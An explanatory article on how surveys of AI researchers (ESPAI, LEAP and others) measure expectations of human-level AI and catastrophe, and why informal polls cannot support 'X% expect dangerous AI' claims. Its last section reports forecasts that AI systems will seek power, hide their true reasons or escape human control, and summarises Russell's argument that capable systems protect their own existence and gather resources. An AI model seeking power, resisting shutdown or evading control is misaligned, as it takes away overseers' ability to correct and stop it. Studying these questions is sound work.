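# How Many AI Researchers and Technologists Expect Dangerously Autonomous AI Within Two Decades, and Why Informal Polls Cannot Tell Us

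## What the claim says, and the terms needed to judge it

People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) often make claims like "X% of people in tech expect dangerous AI within 20 years." Sometimes the figure comes from a survey of researchers, a kind of study that goes back to at least 2009, and sometimes from a social network poll that a few thousand strangers answered.

People who make this claim are usually worried about dangerous autonomy, meaning AI that pursues goals over long periods without human direction, in ways that cause serious harm and that people cannot reliably stop. No major survey uses that phrase, so any percentage quoted for it comes from a question about something else. Judging the claim requires finding that question and establishing whose opinion the figure describes, what event they had in mind, by what year, and what it means to "expect" it.

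Two headlines show how easily the parts of the claim get mixed up. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* is about machines' ability to do work. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* is about a catastrophe, and its opening sentence adds that AI will become uncontrollable. Both articles draw on the same 2023 survey. A reader who half remembers them can combine them into a single prediction, a 50% chance of uncontrollable superhuman AI in twenty years, that nobody asked the researchers about.

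That survey is part of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a series that the research project AI Impacts has run four times among researchers who have published at leading AI venues. The other main source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the Forecasting Research Institute has repeatedly surveyed the same people since 2025. The panel consists of AI experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments.

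### Whose opinion

"People in tech" covers at least four groups: researchers who publish at AI venues, staff of the companies that build the most capable models, software engineers, and executives. These groups overlap, but a figure for one does not apply to another. They also differ in whether a pollster can get a list of their members. A list used to choose whom to invite to a survey is called a sampling frame. With a sampling frame, a pollster can draw a random sample, which is a set of people chosen purely by chance, each with a known probability of selection.

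Publishing researchers are easy to list, because conferences and journals print their names. For the 2023 ESPAI, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from the previous year's papers at six venues and found e-mail addresses for 92% of them (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). They wrote to everyone they could reach, whereas in 2022 they had written to a random half of the authors at two venues because they were sharing the addresses with another survey team. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) contrasts this direct contact with "organic spread", in which people pass a survey on to one another.

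Even a good sampling frame covers a rather narrow group. The ESPAI list includes a doctoral student with one accepted paper but omits an engineer who trains large models and never publishes. Pew Research Center's *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 1,013 experts living in the United States, drawn from a list of authors and presenters at 21 conferences. It deliberately included people who work on the business uses, social effects and ethics of AI as well as its technical side. Pew's "AI experts" and ESPAI's "AI researchers" are therefore different populations, though a newspaper may use the terms interchangeably.

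Outsiders have no comparable list of the staff of frontier laboratories, the companies at the leading edge of model development. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, counted five such companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. To recruit people from these companies and from universities, they searched for authors of relevant papers, approached participants in conference workshops, and used their own contacts and "snowball" referrals, in which each interviewee suggests others. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25, of whom seven worked at a frontier company at the time and four had done so before. Such interviews are a sensible way to learn how these people reason, but they can't give a percentage for laboratory staff as a whole, because nobody knows how the people who could be reached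 this way differ from the rest.

Software engineers are far more numerous and even harder to list, since most countries don't require a licence to write code. The best-known surveys of them rely on volunteers. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, announced its latest survey in *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open for human developers only* (2026), in which it urged people who had finished to share the survey as widely as they could. OECD.AI's *Stack Overflow Survey*, which describes the observatory's use of data from earlier editions, lists the recruiting channels (site messages, blog posts, e-mail lists, banner advertisements and social media) and warns that respondents are likely to be highly engaged members of the site. The software company JetBrains also recruits through advertisements and referrals, but according to its *Developer Ecosystem 2025 Methodology*,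 its analysts then weight the answers to match the number of professional developers in each region. This weighting can correct for a shortage of, say, Japanese respondents, but not for any difference in opinion between Japanese developers who clicked on the advertisement and those who did not.

Executives fall somewhere in between. Public companies name their senior officers, so a researcher with enough time could compile a sampling frame for those firms. Doing the same for private start-ups, which matter a good deal in AI, would be harder. LEAP's experts include industry leaders, but also scientists, economists and policy researchers, so its expert figures do not describe executives in particular.

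A frame also makes it possible to state a response rate, the share of people successfully contacted who answered. In the 2023 ESPAI, 18,459 addresses worked and 2,778 people replied, which is 15%. Field and colleagues got 25 interviews from 182 invitations, or about 14%. The two rates are nearly the same but the groups are very different, so a response rate is a poor guide to what a survey can support unless the reader also knows who was contacted.

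A self-selected poll is open to anyone who sees it and chooses to vote. It has no sampling frame, and the number of people who saw it but didn't vote is generally unknown, so a response rate usually can't be calculated. A result reported as "X% of people in tech" therefore means X% of those who voted.

### Which event

Dangerous autonomy, as defined above, has four parts: the AI has a dangerous capability, it directs its own actions over long periods, serious harm follows, and people fail to control it. Each can occur without the others. For example, a fraudster can do harm with a system that has no goals of its own, and a system can run a factory unattended for years without hurting anyone.

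Most of the famous survey numbers concern only capability. The central term in ESPAI is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Grace and colleagues told respondents arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as serving on a jury, to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to assume that human science continues without major disruption.

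"Unaided" is the word most likely to mislead here. It means that no human helps with the task. The machine need not choose its own tasks, so a perfectly obedient one that waits for instructions could satisfy the definition. HLMI therefore does not require self-direction, harm or loss of control. It requires only that machines can do the work, whether or not anyone uses them for it.

Other respondents in the same survey answered a question about full automation of labor, or FAOL, which concerns occupations. An occupation counts as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, again excluding jobs whose purpose depends on a human doing them. FAOL arrives when, for every occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply". The machines need not exist yet, let alone have displaced anyone. FAOL omits the same three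 parts of the event as HLMI does. The two definitions look nearly equivalent, but respondents have given very different dates for them.

Professional readers also get these definitions wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's instruction about feasibility rules out. It also defines HLMI by an older and much lower standard, from a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, under which a machine need only do most human professions as well as a typical person. HLMI therefore refers to two different thresholds, and a forecast date for one cannot be used for the other.

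LEAP has its own target, artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
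- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

This target is narrower than HLMI because it excludes physical work such as plumbing and surgery, and looser on price because only HLMI must be cheaper than a person. But it is stricter in requiring that the system be on sale, so a model that a company kept for its own use would not count, however capable. A footnote in the same publication defines the target more loosely still, as a commercial system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Neither version covers goals, harm or control.

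Sarma and colleagues give two reasons for caution about treating these capability milestones as a stand-in for the danger. A system might qualify as AGI on economic definitions and still lack the autonomous pursuit of goals that worries safety researchers. Systems well short of AGI might already be dangerous in cybersecurity, biology or persuasion. A forecast for HLMI therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on a forecast of dangerous autonomy.

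Suppose a respondent gives a 60% chance that AI will have the necessary capability by 2046. She then gives a 50% chance that such AI will act on its own direction for long periods, a 20% chance that serious harm will follow, and a 50% chance that people will be unable to stop it, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Her probability for the whole event is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 3%, so quoting her 60% as a forecast of dangerous AI would overstate it by a factor of twenty. Another respondent might also give 60% for capability but think the later steps nearly certain, which would put her probability for the whole event close to 60%. A question about capability alone cannot distinguish these two people.

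Some ESPAI questions are closer to the claim. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits, including taking actions to attain power. That question specifies a date and something like self-direction, but does not mention harm. They also asked for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. This question explicitly includes a failure of control, but it has no deadline and describes a harm far worse than "serious".

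### By what year

The year that "within twenty years" refers to depends on when the forecast was made. It is 2036 for the first ESPAI in 2016, 2043 for the 2023 edition, and 2044 for the 2024 edition, which AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents. Counted from today, it is 2046. People who repeat an old figure tend to keep the phrase and leave out the starting year, so the forecast moves a year later with each year that they repeat it.

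A person who in 2023 gave an event a 40% chance of happening by 2043, and who had learned nothing since, would have to give it at least a 40% chance of happening by 2046, because the longer period contains the shorter one. But AI researchers have learned a great deal since 2023, and finding out how far they have changed their minds requires a new survey, because nobody can work it out from the old answers.

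The original question may also not have had a twenty-year deadline. Half the ESPAI respondents gave probabilities for fixed horizons, which for HLMI were 10, 20 and 40 years, so the data include direct answers for 2043. (For other milestones the last horizon was 50 years, a mismatch that began as a mistake in an earlier edition and that the team kept for consistency.) The other half gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Only one of the extinction questions had a time limit, and it was 100 years. Turning an answer about the next century, or about all time, into an answer about two decades requires extra assumptions.

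LEAP's date for AGI is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Panelists first gave the probability that it would, and then the year in which they expected it if it did. A panelist might give a 70% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, a 40% chance that it arrives by 2046. That panelist's overall probability of AGI by 2046 is 28%, so quoting the 40% alone would overstate the forecast.

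### What "expect" means

In ordinary speech, to expect something is to think it more likely than not. On that reading, "X% of researchers expect dangerous AI" means that X% of researchers put its probability above 50%. Surveys of AI researchers seldom publish that percentage. They usually publish a summary of the probabilities researchers gave, which can be a very different number.

Ten imaginary respondents each give a probability that some event will happen by 2046. If all ten say 45%, the average probability is 45%, but the share who think the event more likely than not is zero. If five say 90% and five say 10%, the average and the share are both 50%. A headline saying "45% of experts expect" the event would be false in the first case, because none of them do. A headline saying "50% of experts expect" it would be true in the second case, but only because the average and the share happen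 to be equal.

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ordered from lowest to highest, or the point halfway between the two middle answers if the number of answers is even. A few very high answers raise the average but don't change the median, as the last line of this table shows.

| Ten imaginary respondents | Average | Median | Share above 50% | Share at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
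| All ten say 45% | 45% | 45% | 0% | 100% |
| Five say 90%, five say 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Seven say 5%, three say 60% | 21.5% | 5% | 30% | 30% |

The last column is included because Grace and colleagues report this kind of share, along with the average and the median, for their questions on extremely bad outcomes. The share is useful because a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe is enough to worry about, but it doesn't measure how many people expect a catastrophe. In the first row, for example, everyone passes the 10% mark but no one expects the event.

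For dates, the ESPAI team publishes an aggregate forecast, which is a single curve showing probability over time. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fits a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averages the curves. The height of the aggregate curve at 2046 is therefore an average probability, not the proportion of researchers who expect the event by then. The year in which the curve crosses 50% also may not match any respondent's own estimate. If five people give a 90% probability that the event will happen by 2046 and five give 10%, the aggregate curve crosses 50% in that year, although none of the ten gave a probability near 50% for it.

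"Expect" can also refer to a forecast of other people's judgments, and this meaning has caused confusion in practice. In a report on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute gave a percentage as the average expert's estimate of the chance that AI progress by 2030 would be "rapid". The panelists had actually been asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description when 2030 came. The pseudonymous blogger titotal explained the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute corrected its text. One of titotal's examples uses a related question, the chance that the panel as a whole will choose "rapid". Suppose someone thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening. They also think the panel would have a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if it happened and a 20% chance of choosing it if it didn't. That person should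 put the chance of a "rapid" verdict at 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%, well above their 23% estimate for rapid progress itself. It is unclear whether respondents reasoned this way, and at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading the question.

The institute's researchers asked indirectly because nobody can score a forecast of "rapid progress" if people in 2030 still disagree about whether it happened, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. titotal accepted the point and suggested asking both questions, one for belief and one for scoring. In LEAP's 2026 AGI question, which has the same indirect form, panelists gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Each answer combines a belief about AI with a belief about the panel, so a panelist who distrusts their colleagues' judgement may give a number that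 doesn't match their own view of the technology.

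## When AI researchers expect AI to match or exceed people

Grace and colleagues list nine surveys of AI experts run by different teams between 2009 and 2019, including the first ESPAI. The dates for human-level AI from such surveys depend heavily on what each team asked about and how it combined the answers into a single date.

### Surveys before ChatGPT

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports one of the nine surveys, conducted in 2012 and 2013. At the time, some people feared superintelligent AI within a few decades and others considered the subject science fiction, so Müller and Bostrom wanted to measure how opinion was distributed. Their median respondent gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

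In 2016, 352 researchers answered the first ESPAI, and their aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. That is one to two decades later than Müller and Bostrom's date, but the earlier survey set a much lower standard for HLMI, so the gap doesn't show that researchers had grown more sceptical. Zhang and colleagues ran the last of the nine surveys in 2019, about three years before ChatGPT came out.

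### The 2022, 2023 and 2024 editions of ESPAI

AI Impacts ran the second ESPAI from June 12 to August 3, 2022, and received replies from 738 authors from two large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The aggregate forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. AI Impacts' first write-up, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), put the 50% date at 2059, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. The expected wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but six years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date had moved only two years earlier.

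The third edition, with its 2,778 respondents, ran from October 5 to 24, 2023, and added authors from the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR. The team assigned people at random to different questions, so that 1,714 answered the one about HLMI and 774 the one about FAOL. This time the HLMI forecast reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The 50% date had moved thirteen years in the fifteen months or so between the surveys. (The FAOL forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116.)

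| ESPAI edition | Respondents | Year in which the HLMI forecast reaches 50% | Distance at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 37 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years |

The thirteen-year shift looks like a real change of opinion. Researchers from the four added venues answered much like those from the original two, so the wider invitation list doesn't explain it. Grace and colleagues also tested the shift among respondents who gave years rather than probabilities, and found a difference that chance would very rarely produce (p = 0.0001). They note that the year before the 2023 survey included the launch of ChatGPT, two widely signed open letters on AI safety and the first moves toward regulation by governments around the world. We can't tell from the answers which of these mattered most.

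Forecasts for narrower tasks moved much less. Grace and colleagues asked when each of 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Each task drew about 250 estimates. Respondents gave all but six of the tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years, and the list included folding laundry, building a payment website from scratch and writing a song that could pass for a new Taylor Swift hit. For the 32 tasks that were also in the 2022 survey, the 50% date moved one year earlier on average, though it moved later for 11 of them. It is odd that forecasts for individual tasks moved by one year on average when the forecast for all tasks together moved by thirteen. This may be partly because most of the individual tasks already looked close in 2022, so their dates had little room to move.

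The 2023 survey also checked the direct answers by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If a researcher has spent ten years in an area and thinks it covered a third of the distance in that time, the rest would take another twenty years at the same pace. Grace and colleagues made this projection for each respondent and got a median of 19 years, not far from the 24 years of the direct HLMI forecast. The projection assumes a constant pace, but 60% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and only 17% thought it had been faster in the first half.

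AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports answers from three separate groups of about 300, each asked a different question about AI that goes well beyond people. One group estimated the chance that, once HLMI existed, there would be machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions". The median was 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within thirty. Another group estimated the chance that HLMI would make global technological improvement dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten. The median was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. The third group judged the argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do nearly all research and development and so speed up their own improvement. Of that group, 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely, and the rest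 put it at about even. The typical researcher therefore expected more than two years to pass between machines that beat human workers at every task and machines that are vastly better, so 2047 is not a forecast date for superintelligence.

AI Impacts has also announced results from the 2024 edition, which surveyed 1,580 researchers. According to the announcement's title, they see advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". AI Impacts calls this edition the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, a description that fits the 2023 edition better. The announcement gives no year for HLMI, so the 2023 edition is the one to use for calculations.

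### From three answers to one curve

The year 2047 comes from the aggregate forecast, and the smooth curve that the analysts fitted to each person's three answers is a gamma distribution. This is a standard mathematical description of a waiting time, and two numbers define it: k, which controls the shape, and θ (theta), which stretches the curve along the time axis. The density at t years is

f(t) = t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) · θ^k)

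where Γ is the gamma function, which makes the total area under the curve equal to 1. The area from 0 to t, called F(t), is the probability that the event happens within t years. For each respondent, the analysts chose the k and θ that make the following sum as small as possible:

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the three probabilities in the person's answers, and t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the matching numbers of years. For example, someone might say HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 years fits these answers closely, giving 10%, 50% and 88% at those points.

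The analysts then average the heights of the curves and find the years in which the average reaches 10%, 50% or any other level. The "median estimate" of 2047 that Sarma and colleagues report is the year in which the average of 1,714 curves passes 50%, though a reader could easily mistake it for the middle researcher's answer.

For the early years, averaging the heights gives extra weight to respondents who expect HLMI soon. Most people give a low probability for the near future, and nobody can answer below zero, so a minority with high answers pulls the average up. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) summarises the raw 2023 answers, which show the effect. Among respondents who gave the chance of HLMI within ten years, the mean was 18.3% and the median was 10%.

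Averaging the years would be much worse. The median estimate for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, but the mean was 1,310 years because a few people wrote enormous numbers. For a 90% chance, the mean was about 457,000 years.

Forecasts can also be combined by averaging their odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, and the geometric mean of two odds is the square root of their product. Adamczewski compares a pair of forecasts of 1% and 10% with a pair of 0.1% and 10%. The ordinary average barely changes, from 5.5% to 5.05%, although one forecast is ten times lower. The geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. That seems fairer if people mean their extreme answers literally, but the method works poorly on the ESPAI data because many respondents gave a probability of exactly 0% or 100%,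 and one such answer can move the whole result to the same extreme.

The published graphs show a narrow band around the average curve. The band shows the statistical uncertainty about the average, and it was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample had grown, not because researchers had come to agree. Adamczewski points out that a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph.

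### What the reanalysis changed

Adamczewski recalculated the 2023 forecasts with new code, which AI Impacts plans to use for later editions. He replaced the mean of the curves with the median, used more flexible curves than the gamma distribution, showed the range of individual forecasts, and combined the answers about HLMI and FAOL into a single forecast, weighting the two questions equally.

| | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
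|---|---|---|---|
| Original analysis, HLMI only | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Adamczewski, HLMI and FAOL combined | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 50% date moves 26 years later, almost entirely because the FAOL answers were added. With HLMI alone, Adamczewski's methods give nearly the same 50% date as the original ones. Switching to the median matters more at the two ends of the curve, because a median curve starts lower than a mean curve and finishes higher. Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low". He chose it partly for convenience, since it gives the same result whether one combines probabilities or years.

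He argues that the questions should be combined because they describe almost the same event. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, every occupation should be automatable too. He also argues that people will quote one number whatever the analysts publish, and that publishing two lets them choose. He looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, seven of which gave a date for human-level AI. Six of those quoted only the HLMI forecast, and one quoted both the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. AI Impacts had conceded in its 2022 write-up that leaving out the FAOL data made the headline date "biasedly" incomplete.

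The middle of two incompatible answers may not be anybody's opinion. If researchers give dates decades apart for nearly the same thing, perhaps they have no settled view, and 2073 represents their opinion no better than 2047 does. Adamczewski acknowledges this objection but replies that the original analysts had already merged two ways of asking about dates that also produce very different answers, so anyone who rejects merging on principle must reject 2047 as well. That seems right, though it is a better argument for distrusting both dates than for adopting his. He would rather people quoted two points on the curve than a single year, saying that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 and likely (80%) to be feasible by 2103.

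Adamczewski's most technical criticism, that the fitted curves often misrepresent people's answers, turned out to matter least. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers and each person gave three answers, so the curve often can't pass through all of them. In the worst cases it matched two answers exactly and took no account of the third. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which cuts the chance of it not happening by then from one in ten to one in 5,000. Adamczewski blames the fitting method, which minimizes squared differences and so treats a gap of five percentage points near 99% like the same gap near 50%. He prefers a penalty called log loss. If a person says p and the curve gives q, the log loss is −[p · log(q) + (1 − p) · log(1 − q)], which becomes very large when q is wrongly close to 0 or 1. He informally estimates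 that more than 15% of the original fits were extremely poor, but the aggregate forecast hardly changed when he replaced them.

### How many researchers expect HLMI within twenty years

The raw answers come closer than the dates 2047 and 2073 to showing what share of researchers expect HLMI by a given year. Half of the HLMI respondents gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years after 2023, and Adamczewski summarises these.

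| Chance of HLMI within | Mean | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 18.3% | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| 20 years | 34.7% | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| 40 years | 54.6% | 10% | 50% | 95% |

The average probability of HLMI within twenty years was therefore 34.7% in this half of the sample. Between 15% and 50% of these respondents thought it at least as likely as not, since the table shows a median answer of 30% and an 85th percentile of 75%.

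The other half of the respondents gave years instead, and their median for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, so at least half of them thought HLMI as likely as not by 2043. AI Impacts had assigned respondents to the two groups at random, and only the form of the question differed. A writer could therefore use the same survey to report accurately either that at most half of AI researchers give HLMI an even chance within twenty years or that at least half do.

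The aggregate forecast, which merges the two groups, falls between them, at 20% in 2031 and 50% in 2047. A straight line between those points gives about 43% in 2043. Individual researchers disagreed widely. In Adamczewski's combined forecast, a quarter of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

### LEAP and the chance of AGI by 2046

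Each edition of ESPAI has a new set of respondents, so some of the change between editions could come from who replied. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same LEAP panel roughly every month, so it can compare the same people's answers over time. One repeated question uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity, level 9 is a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average level that experts expected AI to reach by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the average among superforecasters rose from 7.50 to 7.89. These averages cover only the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both waves, so the increases reflect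 modest changes in people's views.

The institute asked about AGI in Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a median chance of 80%, but their median year was slightly earlier, 2047.

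These numbers allow a rough estimate for 2046, twenty years after the survey. If the probability rises evenly from 25% in 2039 to 50% in 2050, it reaches 25% + (7/11) × 25%, or about 41%, in 2046. This is conditional on the panel agreeing at some point before 2100, so the overall estimate is 0.8 × 0.41, or about one third. The rise may not be even, but the conditional probability in 2046 must still be between 25% and 50%, which keeps the overall estimate between 20% and 40%.

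A more serious problem is that the calculation multiplies two group medians, which may belong to different people. Suppose there are only three panelists:

| Imaginary panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2046, if before 2100 | By 2046 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 41% | 33% |
| Second | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Third | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Median | 80% | 41% | 18% |

The product of the two medians is 33%, but the median of the panelists' own overall probabilities is only 18%. Multiplying the medians gives the correct overall median if the panelists who are surest that AGI will come also expect it soonest, because the same person then has the median value for both answers and for their product. This pattern is probably closer to the truth, since doubts about AI progress tend to affect both answers, but only the individual answers could confirm it.

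LEAP's forecast of one third falls between the two ESPAI forecasts for the same year. Linear interpolation of the 2023 aggregate forecasts puts HLMI at about 48% by 2046 and FAOL at under 20%. HLMI should be less likely than LEAP's AGI, because it includes physical work and LEAP's AGI does not, yet its forecast is higher. Some of the difference may be because LEAP requires that the system be on sale and that a majority of the panel recognise it. LEAP's respondents were also different people, and they answered two and a half years later.

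Wave 8 included a forecast slightly more relevant to autonomy. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete by how many hours they would take a human expert. The median LEAP expert gave an even chance that by 2030 a model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. By May 8, three days before it closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. These tests measure whether a model can persist at a long task, but not whether it can direct itself, because a person still chooses the task.

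### Company staff and individual forecasters in late 2026

Neither ESPAI nor LEAP gives a separate figure for the staff of frontier laboratories, but Anthropic has surveyed its own. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while 5% of American workers expected the same of theirs. Like most claims about "people in tech", these figures give the share of people who expect something, but they cover only one company and one kind of capability. Anthropic's staff may know more than outsiders about what is coming, but they also believed in the technology enough to join.

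Some prominent individuals have changed their forecasts since Wave 8 closed. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog post, collects their reactions to a METR report on the pace of AI research. According to the post, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential takeover by AI systems within six to twelve months. The post also has a section on the many sceptics. These people are not a survey sample, so their revisions are a reason to survey researchers again but cannot replace a new survey.

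## How likely researchers think it is that AI will act dangerously or escape control

Forecasts of when HLMI and AGI will arrive concern what machines will be able to do. AI Impacts and other teams have also asked researchers how future AI will behave and how much harm it might cause. One of these questions is fairly close to the claim about dangerous autonomy within twenty years.

### How leading AI systems may behave in 2043

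For the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues drew up a list of eleven traits, four of which concern autonomy and control, and asked for the chance that any of the most advanced AI systems of 2043 would show each one. Between 649 and 667 people rated each trait on a five-step scale: very unlikely (below 10%), unlikely (10–40%), even chance (40–60%), likely (60–90%) and very likely (above 90%).

| Trait of at least some leading AI systems in 2043 | Result |
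|---|---|
| Find unexpected ways to achieve goals | 82.3% said likely or very likely |
| Frequently behave in ways that are surprising to humans | 69.1% said likely or very likely |
| Can be trusted to accurately explain their actions | Median answer "even chance" |
| Take actions to attain power | Median answer below "even chance" |

The last of these, power-seeking, is the closest match to the claim, and it was the only one of the eleven traits with a median below "even chance". At least half of the respondents therefore rated it unlikely or very unlikely. Some of the rest will have chosen "even chance", so only a minority of the researchers expected it.

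That result is more striking because the scenario required so little. A single leading system would be enough, and it wouldn't have to succeed, hurt anyone or resist being switched off. The question also doesn't define "power". One respondent may have pictured a program that secretly copies itself onto other computers, and another a trading program that builds up capital for the bank that owns it. The second respondent could answer "very likely" without expecting any AI to disobey.

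The two traits at the top of the table are much less alarming than they may sound. A chess program that finds a winning move nobody had considered achieves its goal in an unexpected way and surprises people, but it does no harm. These traits become dangerous when the unexpected method is harmful and nobody notices in time, but the respondents were not rating that possibility.

Grace and colleagues call power-seeking "arguably the most sinister" of the traits because it is central to one argument for extinction-level danger. AI Impacts showed another group of respondents a version of that argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell argues that it is difficult to write down what people value, and that a capable system will tend to protect its own existence and gather resources because both help it finish whatever task it has. He adds that a system whose objective depends on only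 some of the variables it can affect will often push the others to extreme values. For instance, a delivery system designed only for speed would create any amount of noise and danger on the roads to save a second.

Of the 1,322 people who judged this argument, 54% thought it pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 14% thought the problem was unimportant or not a real problem. The typical rating for power-seeking in 2043 was low, but a problem can still be important because it will arise after 2043, or because people will have to work hard to prevent it before then.

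People who can get a true account of an AI system's reasons have a better chance of catching a dangerous plan. In the paper by Grace and colleagues, 61% of the 912 researchers who answered said it was unlikely or very unlikely that users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Only about 20% gave it better than even odds. The median answer for 2043 was higher, but that question concerned "at least some" systems rather than typical ones, so the condition was easier to meet.

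### Extinction and loss of control

Newspapers most often quote numbers from three other questions in the same survey. AI Impacts asked each respondent only one of them. The most relevant asks for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" will cause human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power. The other two ask about "future AI advances" instead, and one of them adds a limit of 100 years.

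| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Time limit | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

In the middle row, respondents asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave higher answers than those asked about extinction from AI advances in general, even though loss of control is only one way such advances could cause extinction. AI Impacts divided respondents at random, so the wording is the most likely reason for the difference.

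About half of the researchers in this table gave at least a one-in-ten chance that people's failure to control AI would end in extinction or something comparable, which does not mean that half of them expect it. Grace and colleagues also report the interquartile range, the distance between the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way up the ordered list. For the control question, it was 29 percentage points. The lower answer can't be above the median of 10%, so the upper one is at most 39%. At least three quarters of respondents therefore put the chance at 39% or less, and at most a quarter thought the outcome more likely than not.

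The questions' time limits, or lack of them, make a twenty-year figure even harder to derive. Two of the three questions have no deadline, so a respondent who wrote 10% may have been thinking of 2035 or of 2300. The third has a deadline of 2123. Its mean, 14.4%, is only slightly lower than the mean for the same question without a deadline, which suggests that respondents expected most of the danger to fall within the coming century, but doesn't show when. If the risk were the same every year, 14.4% over 100 years would mean about 3% over the first twenty. If researchers think the danger will peak soon after HLMI arrives, the twenty-year figure could be much higher or lower, depending on when they expect HLMI.

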